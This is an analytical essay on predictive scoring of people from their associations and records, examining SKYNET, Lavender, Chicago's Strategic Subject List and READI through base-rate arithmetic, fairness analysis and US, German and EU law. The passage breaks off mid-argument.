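
### Working out precision

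The insurer with 1,000 customers flagged eight of its ten fraudsters and 42 honest people. Its hit rate, the share of offenders it flagged, was 80%, and its false positive rate was about 4.2%.

In a population of *N* people with base rate *b*, a system with hit rate *h* and false positive rate *f* flags *N* × *b* × *h* offenders and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* innocent people. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

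precision = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For the insurer this gives 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.042), or 16%. If only one customer in 10,000 committed fraud, the same system's precision would be 0.2%.

The formula is simpler in odds:

odds that a flagged person is an offender = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *h*/*f*

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of being flagged, here about 19. When offenders are very rare, halving the false positive rate almost doubles precision. Catching every fraudster instead of 80% would raise precision by only about a quarter.

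### SKYNET's 55 million phones

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides leaked by Edward Snowden, describes a search of Pakistani phone records for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The idea was reasonable, because the CIA had used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden, according to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides.

The analysts trained a random forest to distinguish seven phones belonging to known couriers from 100,000 phones chosen at random, using data such as each phone's movements and its owner's calling habits. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. The analysts then scored about 55 million phones.

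This detector looked for phones used in similar ways rather than following calls outwards from suspects. Other parts of the programme did use ties between people. A second set of NSA slides, *SKYNET* (2015), lists being one or two hops from a suspect, sharing contacts and travelling with someone as grounds for interest. The threshold arithmetic is the same for both kinds of evidence.

The slides report false alarm rates (also called false positive rates) at a threshold that misses half the couriers. A simpler method, which compared each phone with the couriers' average profile, had a rate of 20% at best, enough to flag 11 million innocent people's phones. The random forest cut the rate to 0.18%, or about 99,000 phones, and extra training examples cut it further to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones.

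The slides don't estimate how many couriers there were, so the first column below is an assumption.

| Couriers' phones among the 55 million | Couriers' phones flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

With 1,000 couriers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. A test on 100,000 random phones could not confirm a rate that low, because at that rate the test would produce less than one false alarm on average.

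### What a test on seven phones can show

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that the NSA had too few known cases to train and test a model. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes him as saying that testing a model on the records used to train it would be worthless. He later told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

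The slides partly address the complaint about reusing records. The analysts held out each courier's phone in turn, trained the model on the other six and tried to find the missing one. But the slides don't mention holding out the random phones. If the model was trained on those phones as harmless examples, it would give them low scores in the test, and the false alarm rate would look lower than it was.

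Even with held-out phones, the test rests on only seven couriers, and half of seven is three or four. If the model found four, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%, even assuming that the seven were typical couriers. If they all worked the same route, the model may have learned to recognize that route. The 0.008% rate is also imprecise, because it amounts to only eight phones out of 100,000.

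The extra training examples behind that rate came from NSA intelligence reports containing the word "courier". Analysts kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so some of the model's examples were phones that already moved the way the analysts expected couriers to.

The NSA also checked the highest-scoring phones in the list of 55 million. It was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 and six of the top 100, about 46 times the average of 0.13 for a random 100. Compared with the seven-phone test, this is better evidence that the model found people who interested the agency, but it doesn't show that they were couriers. The Intercept reports that some of the monitored phones were linked to members of Pakistan's spy agency and one to a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides also don't show whether any of the 21 were training examples, which would naturally score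 high.

The highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He already had a watchlist number, so he was under suspicion before the model scored him. But a journalist who travels to meet militants will resemble a courier in phone records, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

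### How a good AUC can hide a useless list

Suppose a city of a million people has 100 offenders, and a scoring system ranks all of them just below the top 1% of innocent people. Each offender outranks 99% of innocent people, so the AUC is 0.99. But about 10,000 innocent people rank above every offender, so an agency that only has time to investigate the 1,000 highest-ranked people would find no offenders.

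A second system puts 60 of the offenders at the very top and ranks the other 40 no better than chance. Its AUC is only 0.8 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), yet the first 60 people the agency investigates are all offenders. One of Macskassy and Provost's simulated networks had a milder form of the first problem. Its AUC was respectable, but its top 100 was barely better than a random draw.

An agency that can investigate 100 people should check how many of the 100 highest-scoring people are offenders. The NSA was right to count hits in its top 100, but it needed a better definition of a hit.

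### Choosing a threshold by its costs

The main defence of SKYNET is that it produced a list for analysts to check. According to the second set of slides, a "human in the loop" is needed to evaluate and prioritise the results. Jim Treinen, an executive at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm probably had an advisory role, although he was guessing. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results.

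Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The court called the link between the SKYNET list and the kill list "mere speculation" and noted that he had not alleged that a drone strike had hit or targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. It ruled on what Zaidan had alleged and made no finding about how the agency used its scores. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and where. So phone records did contribute to some strikes, but no public evidence connects the SKYNET list to one.

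How much the purpose matters can be worked out. Suppose that acting against an innocent person does harm *A*, and that failing to act against an offender does harm *M*. If Ben has probability *p* of being an offender, the expected harm of acting is (1 − *p*) × *A* and the expected harm of leaving him alone is *p* × *M*. Acting does less harm when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

If a second look at Ben's insurance claim wastes £50 of staff time when he is honest, and a missed fraud costs £4,950, the insurer should look whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. If wrongly detaining Ben is ten times as bad as leaving an offender free, the threshold for detention is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The factor of ten is a judgement about people's liberty that no dataset can supply, and someone has to make it openly.

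With 1,000 couriers and the lower false alarm rate, SKYNET would flag 4,900 phones, 500 of which would belong to couriers. If analysts spent an hour on each phone, they would need about ten hours for each courier found, which most intelligence agencies would consider worthwhile. At the 0.18% rate, they would need about 200 hours. Detaining everyone flagged at the lower rate would mean locking up about 4,400 innocent people along with the 500 couriers.

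Someone on the shorter list has about a 10% chance of being a courier. To raise that to 91%, analysts taking a second look would need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 90. For someone on the longer list, they would need a ratio of about 2,000. The evidence would have to be independent of the score. Another trip to Peshawar would add little, because the score already reflects the phone's travel.

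The calculation can go wrong if it counts only the hour of staff time a second look takes, because reading Ben's messages or questioning his neighbours harms him even if he is cleared. It also requires a probability, which a health service could get from the NHS app's scores but a police force cannot get from points on a gang form.

### Lavender

In Gaza, officers reportedly used a threshold to decide whom to kill. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the army relied almost completely on the Lavender system in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 in just over 200 hours.

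In a February 2023 presentation, an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024), which bases part of its technical account on the presentation, believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, with people the army already suspected as the positive examples and everyone else unlabelled. Nobody in the data was confirmed innocent, so the army could not measure a false positive rate without further checks.

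The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, wrote the 2021 guidebook that suggests shared chat groups as a feature. It also lists other social connections and repeated changes of phone or address. Such features can quickly become less useful. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. After that, a change of address could hardly distinguish militants from anyone else.

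Some of the labels were reportedly wrong too. Fortune relayed an account that the training data included civil defence workers, so the model may have learned to flag people like them.

The IDF disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said the database was not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack, and that analysts must verify each target independently. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, if both concern the same tool. Both accounts of human checks could be true, because officers may not have followed the verification rule. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

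#### What a 10% error rate would mean

Abraham's sources said the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that this figure came from a random sample, after which the army approved extensive use. The figure probably means that 10% of the people marked, or about 3,700 of 37,000, were not militants. It can't be a false positive rate, because 10% of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people is about 220,000, far more than the system marked.

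If those numbers are right, Lavender's false positive rate was about 0.17%. SKYNET's precision would have been 0.5% at almost the same rate, 0.18%. Lavender's precision would have been 90% because militants made up a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's phone users.

The 90% is also an average, and people near the threshold are usually the least certain cases. Suppose the system was right about 97% of the 30,000 people with the highest scores and 60% of the next 7,000. Its precision over the whole list would still be 90%, but 2,800 of the last 7,000 would not be militants. Officers set the threshold, according to reports that Human Rights Watch cites. If they lowered it to produce more targets, they would add more of these uncertain cases, and a sample taken at the higher threshold would not show how many of the added people were innocent.

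Checking a sample would also miss errors that arise after scoring. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The score might have been right about the phone's former owner, but the army would strike whoever now carried it.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published further details of the army's AI tools. In the version carried by the NZ Herald, the army says such tools have "raised the accuracy" of a human-led process, and an intelligence official says an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, reports that senior officers had debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. The sign-off rule doesn't settle that debate, because an officer can comply with it by approving a name after 20 seconds.

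## What happens after people are flagged, and who bears the errors

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people whom a statistical model had rated unusually likely to be murdered. The commanders got almost no guidance on how to use it. Researchers followed the 426 people for the next year and recorded how police treated them.

### From joint arrests to personal records

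*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version of the Strategic Subject List as a model with only two inputs: the number of homicide victims one hop from a person through joint arrests, and the number two hops away. If police had arrested Ben with Ana, who was later killed, Ben had a one-hop tie to a homicide victim. If police had also arrested Cara with Ben, she had a two-hop tie. Recent arrests counted for more, and each extra tie raised the score by more than the one before. Apart from the joint arrests, Ben's own conduct did not affect his score.

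The ties had some predictive value. Three of the 426 people on the list became homicide victims within a year, about twice the rate among other arrestees with at least one such tie. But the other 423 did not, and 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on the list.

Later versions relied less on people's ties to others. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), training material for version 3 still listed joint arrests with people involved in shootings as an input. Version 5 no longer used them but counted gang affiliation, which can itself rest on association. Version 6, launched under a new name in January 2019, dropped gang affiliation too. Versions 5 and 6 scored people mainly on their age, their own arrests and how often they had been shot or assaulted. The charge of guilt by association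 therefore fits the pilot list of 426 people much better than version 5, which scored almost 400,000.

### What happened to the 426

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood worked at RAND, a policy research institute. The police would not let them choose at random who went on the list, so they built a comparison group from 17,754 other arrestees with a tie to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests and past contact with police, then adjusted for any remaining differences. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 273 people.

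| Outcome in the following year | Estimated likelihood for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Could chance easily explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | Yes |
| Murdered | 1.04 | Yes |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | Yes |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | No |
| At least one recorded street contact with police | 1.48 | No |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | Yes |

The list did not measurably protect anyone. Homicides in the city fell, but the fall had begun months earlier.

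The increase in arrests for shootings is based on nine listed people, compared with five in the matched group. Given the standard error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. Police explained the increase by saying that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects.

Saunders and colleagues thought the list might have helped police solve shootings. But an arrest may not lead to a conviction, and detectives who start from a list will find more evidence against the people on it. The researchers found no sign that the list had provoked more shootings, although the records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests.

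The pilot was a poor test of what a well-run programme could do. In more than two thirds of the 48 presentations researchers watched at police performance meetings, commanders never mentioned the list. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the failure more on how the department had carried out the programme than on the idea of prediction. The pilot is better evidence of what officers do with a list of names when nobody gives them a plan. They mostly contacted people they already knew well, having recorded an average of 41 earlier street contacts with each.

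### How the scores spread

The department went on to score everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. Someone arrested for speeding could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not. This was a serious gap in a system meant to find potential victims.

Any sworn officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. The county sheriff, the mayor's office and state prosecutors had all received some scores, although the department's senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The department used the scores to refer people to social services, and commanders could use them to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

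Many officers did not know what a score meant. The department had recorded about 16% of the people scored by version 5 as gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. Anyone who believed that would have taken a score to mean gang membership, even for the more than 300,000 scored people whom the department had not recorded as gang members.

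The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that the scores had not changed between August 2016 and January 2019 and counted arrests that had not led to convictions. A person whom officers visited because of a score could face harsher charges at the next arrest, even if none of the earlier arrests had led to a conviction. The police department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

### Two men on the list

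Shaquon Thomas, a rapper, had a score above 500, near the top of the list, and had already survived one shooting. In May 2015, when he was 19, someone killed him in what police called a gang feud, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*. His score was an accurate warning that he was in danger, but it did not prevent his death.

Robert McDaniel was 22 when a police commander, Barbara West, visited his home in the summer of 2013. Knight Science Journalism, summarising earlier newspaper reports, says that West knew his best friend had been killed and warned him that he could be killed too. Police had arrested McDaniel several times, but he had only one minor conviction. According to *Heat Listed* (Stroud, 2021), the programme predicted that he would be involved in a shooting but could not determine whether he would fire the gun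 or be shot.

Officers kept coming to his house and the shop where he worked, and neighbours began to suspect he was an informer. A visit from a documentary crew made them more suspicious. According to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, these suspicions led to him being shot twice.

That account cannot prove that the list caused the shootings. McDaniel lived in a dangerous neighbourhood, his friend's death may have put him at risk, and the film crew had also drawn attention to him. But any check of the model's accuracy would count him as a correct prediction, even if he would have been safe if the police had stayed away. When a flag can put someone in danger, later shootings do not reliably show that the flag was right.

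### Offering a job

READI Chicago sent outreach workers, not police, to men at high risk. The programme offered 18 months of work and group therapy. The therapy taught participants to notice and question the thoughts that can turn an argument into a fight. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this offer in a randomised trial of 2,456 men. An algorithm chose some of the men, outreach workers chose others, and a smaller number were leaving jail or prison.

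The selection identified men at high risk. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, about 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Even so, at least 89 of every 100 men in this group were not shot. Men could refuse the offer, and 45% of those who received it never started.

The effect on violence is less certain. The trial found no detectable change in its main measure, which combined being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides than similar men in the control group, or 2.2 fewer per 100, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for having tested three outcomes (p = 0.13).

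Results were much better for men whom outreach workers had referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43%. The researchers had planned to compare the referral routes before they saw the results, which makes this finding more credible. The evidence is weaker for victimisation than for arrests.

The men the algorithm picked had higher predicted risk on average than the men outreach workers referred. But when Bhatt and colleagues compared men with similar predicted risk, those referred by outreach workers were usually involved in more gun violence afterwards. The outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in police records. Among the men they referred, violence fell only for those the algorithm also rated as high risk, so the two methods may work best together.

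Outreach workers sometimes needed months to win a man's trust, and sometimes had to negotiate a truce between him and rivals already in the programme. In interviews for *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025), participants described deep distrust of anyone outside their closest circle. That distrust may help explain why visits from outreach workers and police commanders can have such different results. However, nearly all the interviewees had joined the programme, so the interviews reveal little about why others refused.

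The programme cost about $52,000 per participant, after subtracting the part of the wages that counts as a transfer to the men. The researchers estimate that the benefits were worth four to 18 times the cost, mostly because the harm from shootings is so expensive. The estimate depends heavily on whether the fall in arrests for shootings is real.

READI also brought men at high risk together five days a week. If police had recorded who was with whom at the worksites and fed those ties into a risk score, coming to work would have raised each man's score.

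### How one flag leads to another

Suppose a gang unit uses a points form like Boston's, which gives a person two points for each recorded contact with a known associate and adds them to the database at ten points. Ben has four points for his clothes. Officers stop Ana, a known associate, twice a year while Ben is with her, so after one year he has eight points.

1. Ana's risk score crosses a threshold, and a commander tells officers to make contact with her.
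2. They now stop her three times a year while Ben is with her. Ben reaches ten points and enters the database, though neither of them has changed their behaviour.
3. Ben is now a known associate, so a stop that finds him with Cara gives her two points.
4. Ana gains points for being seen with Ben, which seems to confirm that officers were right to watch her.

How far this spreads depends on how many further flags each flag eventually causes. Call that number *r*. If *r* is below 1, the total number of people flagged is

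total = initial flags ÷ (1 − *r*)

If each flag leads to an average of *r* new ones, 100 initial flags become 200 in all when *r* is 0.5 and 1,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until officers run out of time or of people to stop.

The RAND evaluation provides field evidence for the first step. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one recorded street contact, and the researchers attributed the increase to the list. Commanders had asked for contacts, so part of the increase may come from officers recording more of the contacts they would have made anyway.

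Evidence for the later steps is missing. The researchers did not count the companions named on the contact cards or check whether their scores rose, so they could not estimate *r*. The increase in arrests of all kinds was small enough to be due to chance. Version 1 also did not use street contacts as an input, so a stop could raise a companion's score only if it ended in a joint arrest that put the companion within two hops of a homicide victim, including anyone killed later.

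Chicago left its scores unchanged for more than two years, which also limited the feedback because new arrests could not raise them during that time. After the department updated the scores, extra policing could still affect a person's score through that person's own arrests, but no longer through joint arrests. Neither limit applies to a gang database that officers update after every stop.

### Why innocent people's scores depend on their group

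In a hypothetical city, two groups, A and B, are the same size. Police have labelled 4% of group A and 1% of group B as offenders. Everyone knows 20 people, 18 of them from their own group, and a risk-scoring system flags anyone with at least two labelled contacts. The system has no data on group membership.

An innocent person in group A has on average 18 × 4% + 2 × 1% = 0.74 labelled contacts. In group B the average is 18 × 1% + 2 × 4% = 0.26. If the labels fall at random within each group, the chance of having two or more labelled contacts differs between the groups by an even larger ratio.

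| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average labelled contacts, 90% of ties within the group | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Innocent people flagged | 17% | 3% |
| Average labelled contacts, ties evenly mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9% | 9% |

With segregated ties, an innocent person in group A is about six times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If *h* is the share of ties that stay within a group, and *a* and *b* are the two labelling rates, the difference in the average share of labelled contacts is

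(2*h* − 1) × (*a* − *b*)

This is zero if ties are evenly mixed (*h* = 0.5) or if police label both groups at the same rate. The formula does not depend on why the labelling rates differ. Police may have patrolled group A more heavily, or its members may offend more often. In the second case, the labels would be more accurate, but innocent people in group A would still have higher scores than innocent people in the other group.

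Of the 426 people in Chicago's pilot, 77% were Black, compared with about a third of the city's residents. Among all arrestees with a tie to a homicide victim, 77.5% were Black, so the ranking added almost nothing to a disparity that arrests, ties and homicides had already produced. The inspector general likewise found that the demographic make-up of the people with scores reflected that of arrests.

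### Graph neural networks and group differences

Graph neural networks also average over neighbours, so similar arithmetic applies. *Fairness in Graph Mining*, a survey by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a small network in which most ties join people of the same group. Individual attributes are at first distributed similarly in both groups, but after the neural network passes them along the ties, the numbers it produces for the two groups can be visibly different. This toy example shows that ties can create a group difference, but not how large the difference is in real systems.

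Averaging can narrow the gap between two groups' average scores. In the hypothetical city, the gap falls from 3 percentage points in the labels to 2.4 in the share of labelled contacts. But averaging also removes much of the variation between individuals in the same group, so the remaining gap is larger relative to that variation and a threshold can separate the groups more sharply.

A stricter threshold can increase the relative disparity between groups. If the system requires three labelled contacts instead of two, it flags about 3.6% of innocent people in group A and 0.2% in group B. It flags far fewer innocent people overall, but those in group A are about 18 times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, up from six times.

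A network model does not necessarily widen group differences if ties are well mixed between the groups or if the labels are equally common in both. It should also do less harm if it gives most weight to good information about each individual. When that information is good enough, as it was for predicting gunshot victims in Chicago, leaving out ties reduces accuracy only slightly.

### What the remedies cost

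One remedy is to choose thresholds that give innocent people in both groups a similar chance of being flagged. To see the drawback, suppose that in each group, offenders have three times as many labelled contacts as innocent people.

| Labelled contacts needed for a flag | Innocent people flagged, A | Innocent people flagged, B | Offenders flagged, A | Offenders flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
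| Two for everyone | 17% | 3% | 67% | 18% |
| Three for everyone | 4% | 0.2% | 39% | 4% |
| Three in group A, two in group B | 4% | 3% | 39% | 18% |

Separate thresholds for each group nearly equalise the false positive rates, but the system then catches 39% of group A's offenders instead of 67%. It would also have to record everyone's group. The original rule also misses 82% of the offenders in group B, an error that is easy to overlook and that harms their victims.

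Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use a network to reduce unfairness. Their method creates artificial ties that represent fairness rules, for example between people whose scores ought to be similar, and moves scores towards agreement along those ties. It can aim for similar treatment of similar individuals, equal outcomes between groups, or both. The method performed satisfactorily on standard test datasets, but improving fairness can reduce accuracy, and they map that trade-off across many settings. They also warn that forcing equal flag rates on groups whose true rates differ can make a model inaccurate.

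The method builds its own network from ordinary tables of data, so it has not been tested on a police contact network, which is harder because the ties reflect where officers patrol. It also cannot correct a false label. If the police have wrongly listed Ana, making the scores fairer between groups may spread the effects of that error more evenly, but Ben's score will still be too high.

Auditing a system doesn't reduce its accuracy, because an audit doesn't change the scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes training a second model to predict a person's group from the reasons behind their score. If its predictions are better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently, even if it flags equal shares of both. In the hypothetical city, an auditor who learned that Ben's score came mostly from labelled contacts could guess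 that he belonged to group A, although the system had never recorded his group.

Ferrara also warns against reading too much into small samples. If a system flags 10% of innocent people in every group, an audit of 20 innocent people from one group could easily find none flagged, or four. An auditor who applies a fixed limit might report no discrimination in the first case and discrimination in the second, even though the system treats every group alike. Ferrara's tests adjust for group size and identify samples that are too small to settle the question, as may often be the case for a small minority in one police district.

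## Whether law and ethics allow association to count against a person

Even if a scoring system were accurate and treated every group alike, Ben could still object to losing anything because of who he knows. US courts have heard versions of this objection for decades, many from people whom police searched or arrested because of who they were with.

### Being near a suspect

In *United States v. Di Re* (1948), officers found an informant in a car holding counterfeit petrol-ration coupons, which he said he had got from the driver. Nobody had mentioned Di Re, the front-seat passenger, but the officers arrested him too, and later searched him and found counterfeit coupons under his clothes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because people do not lose their protection against searches merely by sitting in a suspected car. It added that a search "is not made legal by what it turns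 up".

In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that being near a suspect does not by itself give police probable cause, the standard they must generally meet before searching or arresting someone. Police had a warrant to search a public bar and its bartender for heroin, but they also patted down every customer and found six packets of heroin on Ventura Ybarra. The Court held that the suspicion has to concern the particular person being searched, and the officers knew only that Ybarra was in the bar.

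Both men were carrying what the officers were looking for, so an evaluation based only on hits would count both searches as successes. The rule also protects the customers who had nothing on them. They seldom appear in such cases, because a search that finds nothing rarely leads to a trial.

Talking to suspects is not enough either. Maclin (2004), in *The Pringle Case's New Notion of Probable Cause*, cites a 1968 case in which the Court held that police could not reasonably infer that a man was dealing drugs from his conversations with drug addicts over eight hours. A system that scores contacts would probably have raised his risk score for each one.

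However, sharing a car can be enough to justify an arrest. Early one morning in 1999, an officer in Baltimore County stopped a car with three men in it. The driver agreed to a search, and the officer found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine in the back armrest. None of the men would say who owned the drugs or cash, so he arrested all three. Joseph Pringle, the front passenger, later confessed and said the other two knew nothing about the drugs. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his arrest. It reasoned that the drugs and cash suggested dealing, and that a dealer would be unlikely to bring along an innocent person who could give evidence against him.

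If Pringle's confession was true, that reasoning was wrong about two of the three men. This did not make the arrests unlawful, because the Court does not require guilt to be more likely than not and refuses to express probable cause as a percentage. Maclin, who wrote a brief in the case for two groups critical of the arrest, objects that nothing singled out Pringle and that the driver, who owned the car, was the more obvious suspect. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court import*, Maryland's lawyer replied that giving officers more discretion would not automatically send innocent passengers to jail.

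The Court reasoned similarly in a 2018 case about a late-night party in a vacant house. It held that officers could infer from the circumstances, including the condition of the house, that the guests knew they had no right to be there, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*.

The main difference between these cases is how likely an innocent person is to be in the same place. Many innocent people go to bars, but few would be in a car at three in the morning with a stranger's cocaine. It also matters whether other evidence points to someone in particular. Di Re had a stronger position than Pringle because the informant had named the driver and not Di Re.

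By these standards, police could not search Ben merely because he was two hops from Ana. But the rulings cover only searches and arrests, so they don't stop police from adding him to a database or looking up his record, which is where a score based on ties usually starts to affect someone.

A score can also make the *Ybarra* rule harder to apply, because the officer may not know which facts produced it. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes an immigration officer who testified that a raid was based on a lead from a Palantir tool, but who did not know what evidence the tool's recommendations came from. Laperruque also describes drivers who learned only by asking questions or going to court that software had prompted police to stop them. That software had flagged driving or spending patterns, but a judge would have the same difficulty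 reviewing a score based on ties.

### Belonging to a group

A court can treat membership of a group as part of a crime, but it needs evidence of what the member knew and intended. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence for a member of the Communist Party. The law made it a crime to belong to an organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, but the jury also had to find that Scales was an active member, knew of the party's illegal advocacy and specifically intended to bring about a violent overthrow as soon as circumstances allowed.

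The Court wrote that "in our jurisprudence guilt is personal." It compared active membership to conspiracy, in which people are guilty because they join in a criminal plan, even if someone else carries it out. A person who merely joins a group may approve of its crimes without doing anything to help.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar limits to claims for damages in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality. Some people used violence to enforce it, and a state court made participants liable for all the merchants' losses over seven years. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that people are not liable merely because they belonged to a group in which some members were violent. Membership can make a person liable only if the group itself had unlawful goals and the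 person specifically intended to further them.

The points form for Tren de Aragua does not require officers to find knowledge or intent. The government can argue that removing someone from the country is not a criminal punishment, and the Court in *Scales* acknowledged that Congress has much wider power over non-citizens. But the Court also noted that even in deportation cases it had required more than a name on the party's membership rolls.

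These rulings still allow police to use membership as a lead. In *Scales* the Court recognised that a person's registration as a party member could help investigators find evidence of a crime.

### Germany's limits on automated analysis

German constitutional law also restricts how police may search records they already hold. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court struck down provisions that let police in the two states link separate databases and analyse them automatically to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse had used this power thousands of times a year, but police in Hamburg had not yet used it.

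The court accepted that such analysis could reveal signs of a planned crime that officers would otherwise miss. But the two laws set almost no limits on whose data police could include or what methods they could use. With one click, police could build profiles of people and their social circles. An innocent person whose details were on file for an unrelated reason could become a suspect.

In its full judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) explains why an open search is more intrusive than looking up a named person. If officers look up Ben because a witness saw him at a burglary, they start from a fact about him. In an open search, software looks for statistical patterns and only then connects particular people to a possible danger. The court warned that police might act against people who had given no grounds for suspicion "through actions that are attributable to them". It regarded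 automated ratings of a person's dangerousness as especially serious.

Under this ruling, police may use the most intrusive kinds of analysis only if specific facts point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. A state can set a lower threshold if its law tightly limits the data and methods. Police can still use link analysis, but they need a stronger reason for a broader search.

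Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that the country's counter-terrorism database was constitutional in its basic design, but it rejected the provision that added suspects' mere contacts to the database (*Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013*).

A later federal law allowed police to use undercover officers and long-term observation against a suspect's contacts, but only if their contact with the suspect was more than casual and they either knew of the planned offence, stood to benefit from it or were people the suspect could use to commit it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) held that these conditions were not strict enough, because the law let police watch Ben in circumstances where they could not lawfully have watched Ana in a comparable way. The court also held that a prediction about a person generally becomes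 less persuasive with time unless new facts emerge, so the law must limit how long police keep the data.

### The EU's ban on predictions based only on profiling

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. A score computed only from Ben's phone contacts would probably fall under the ban if police used it to predict whether he would offend.

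The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Phone records can prove that Ben called Ana, but the call is not directly linked to a crime unless other evidence shows what it was for.

The word "solely" leaves room for a system that combines ties with other evidence. To prevent evasion, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 require any additional evidence to be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

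The ban also applies only to predictions that someone will commit a crime, so it would not cover a model like the one in Chicago that predicted who would be shot. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes, which would exempt a European equivalent of SKYNET or Lavender.

The Act allows police systems that assess a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, but it classes them as "high-risk" and subjects them to rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. It did not propose delaying or weakening the ban, and companies that break it have been liable to fines since August 2025.

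### The moral argument

Someone who thinks it is wrong in principle to penalise Ben for his tie to Ana could argue as follows:

1. People should be penalised only for their own conduct.
2. Ben's tie to Ana shows only what is common among people with such ties.
3. Evidence of what is common in a group cannot by itself establish what one member did.
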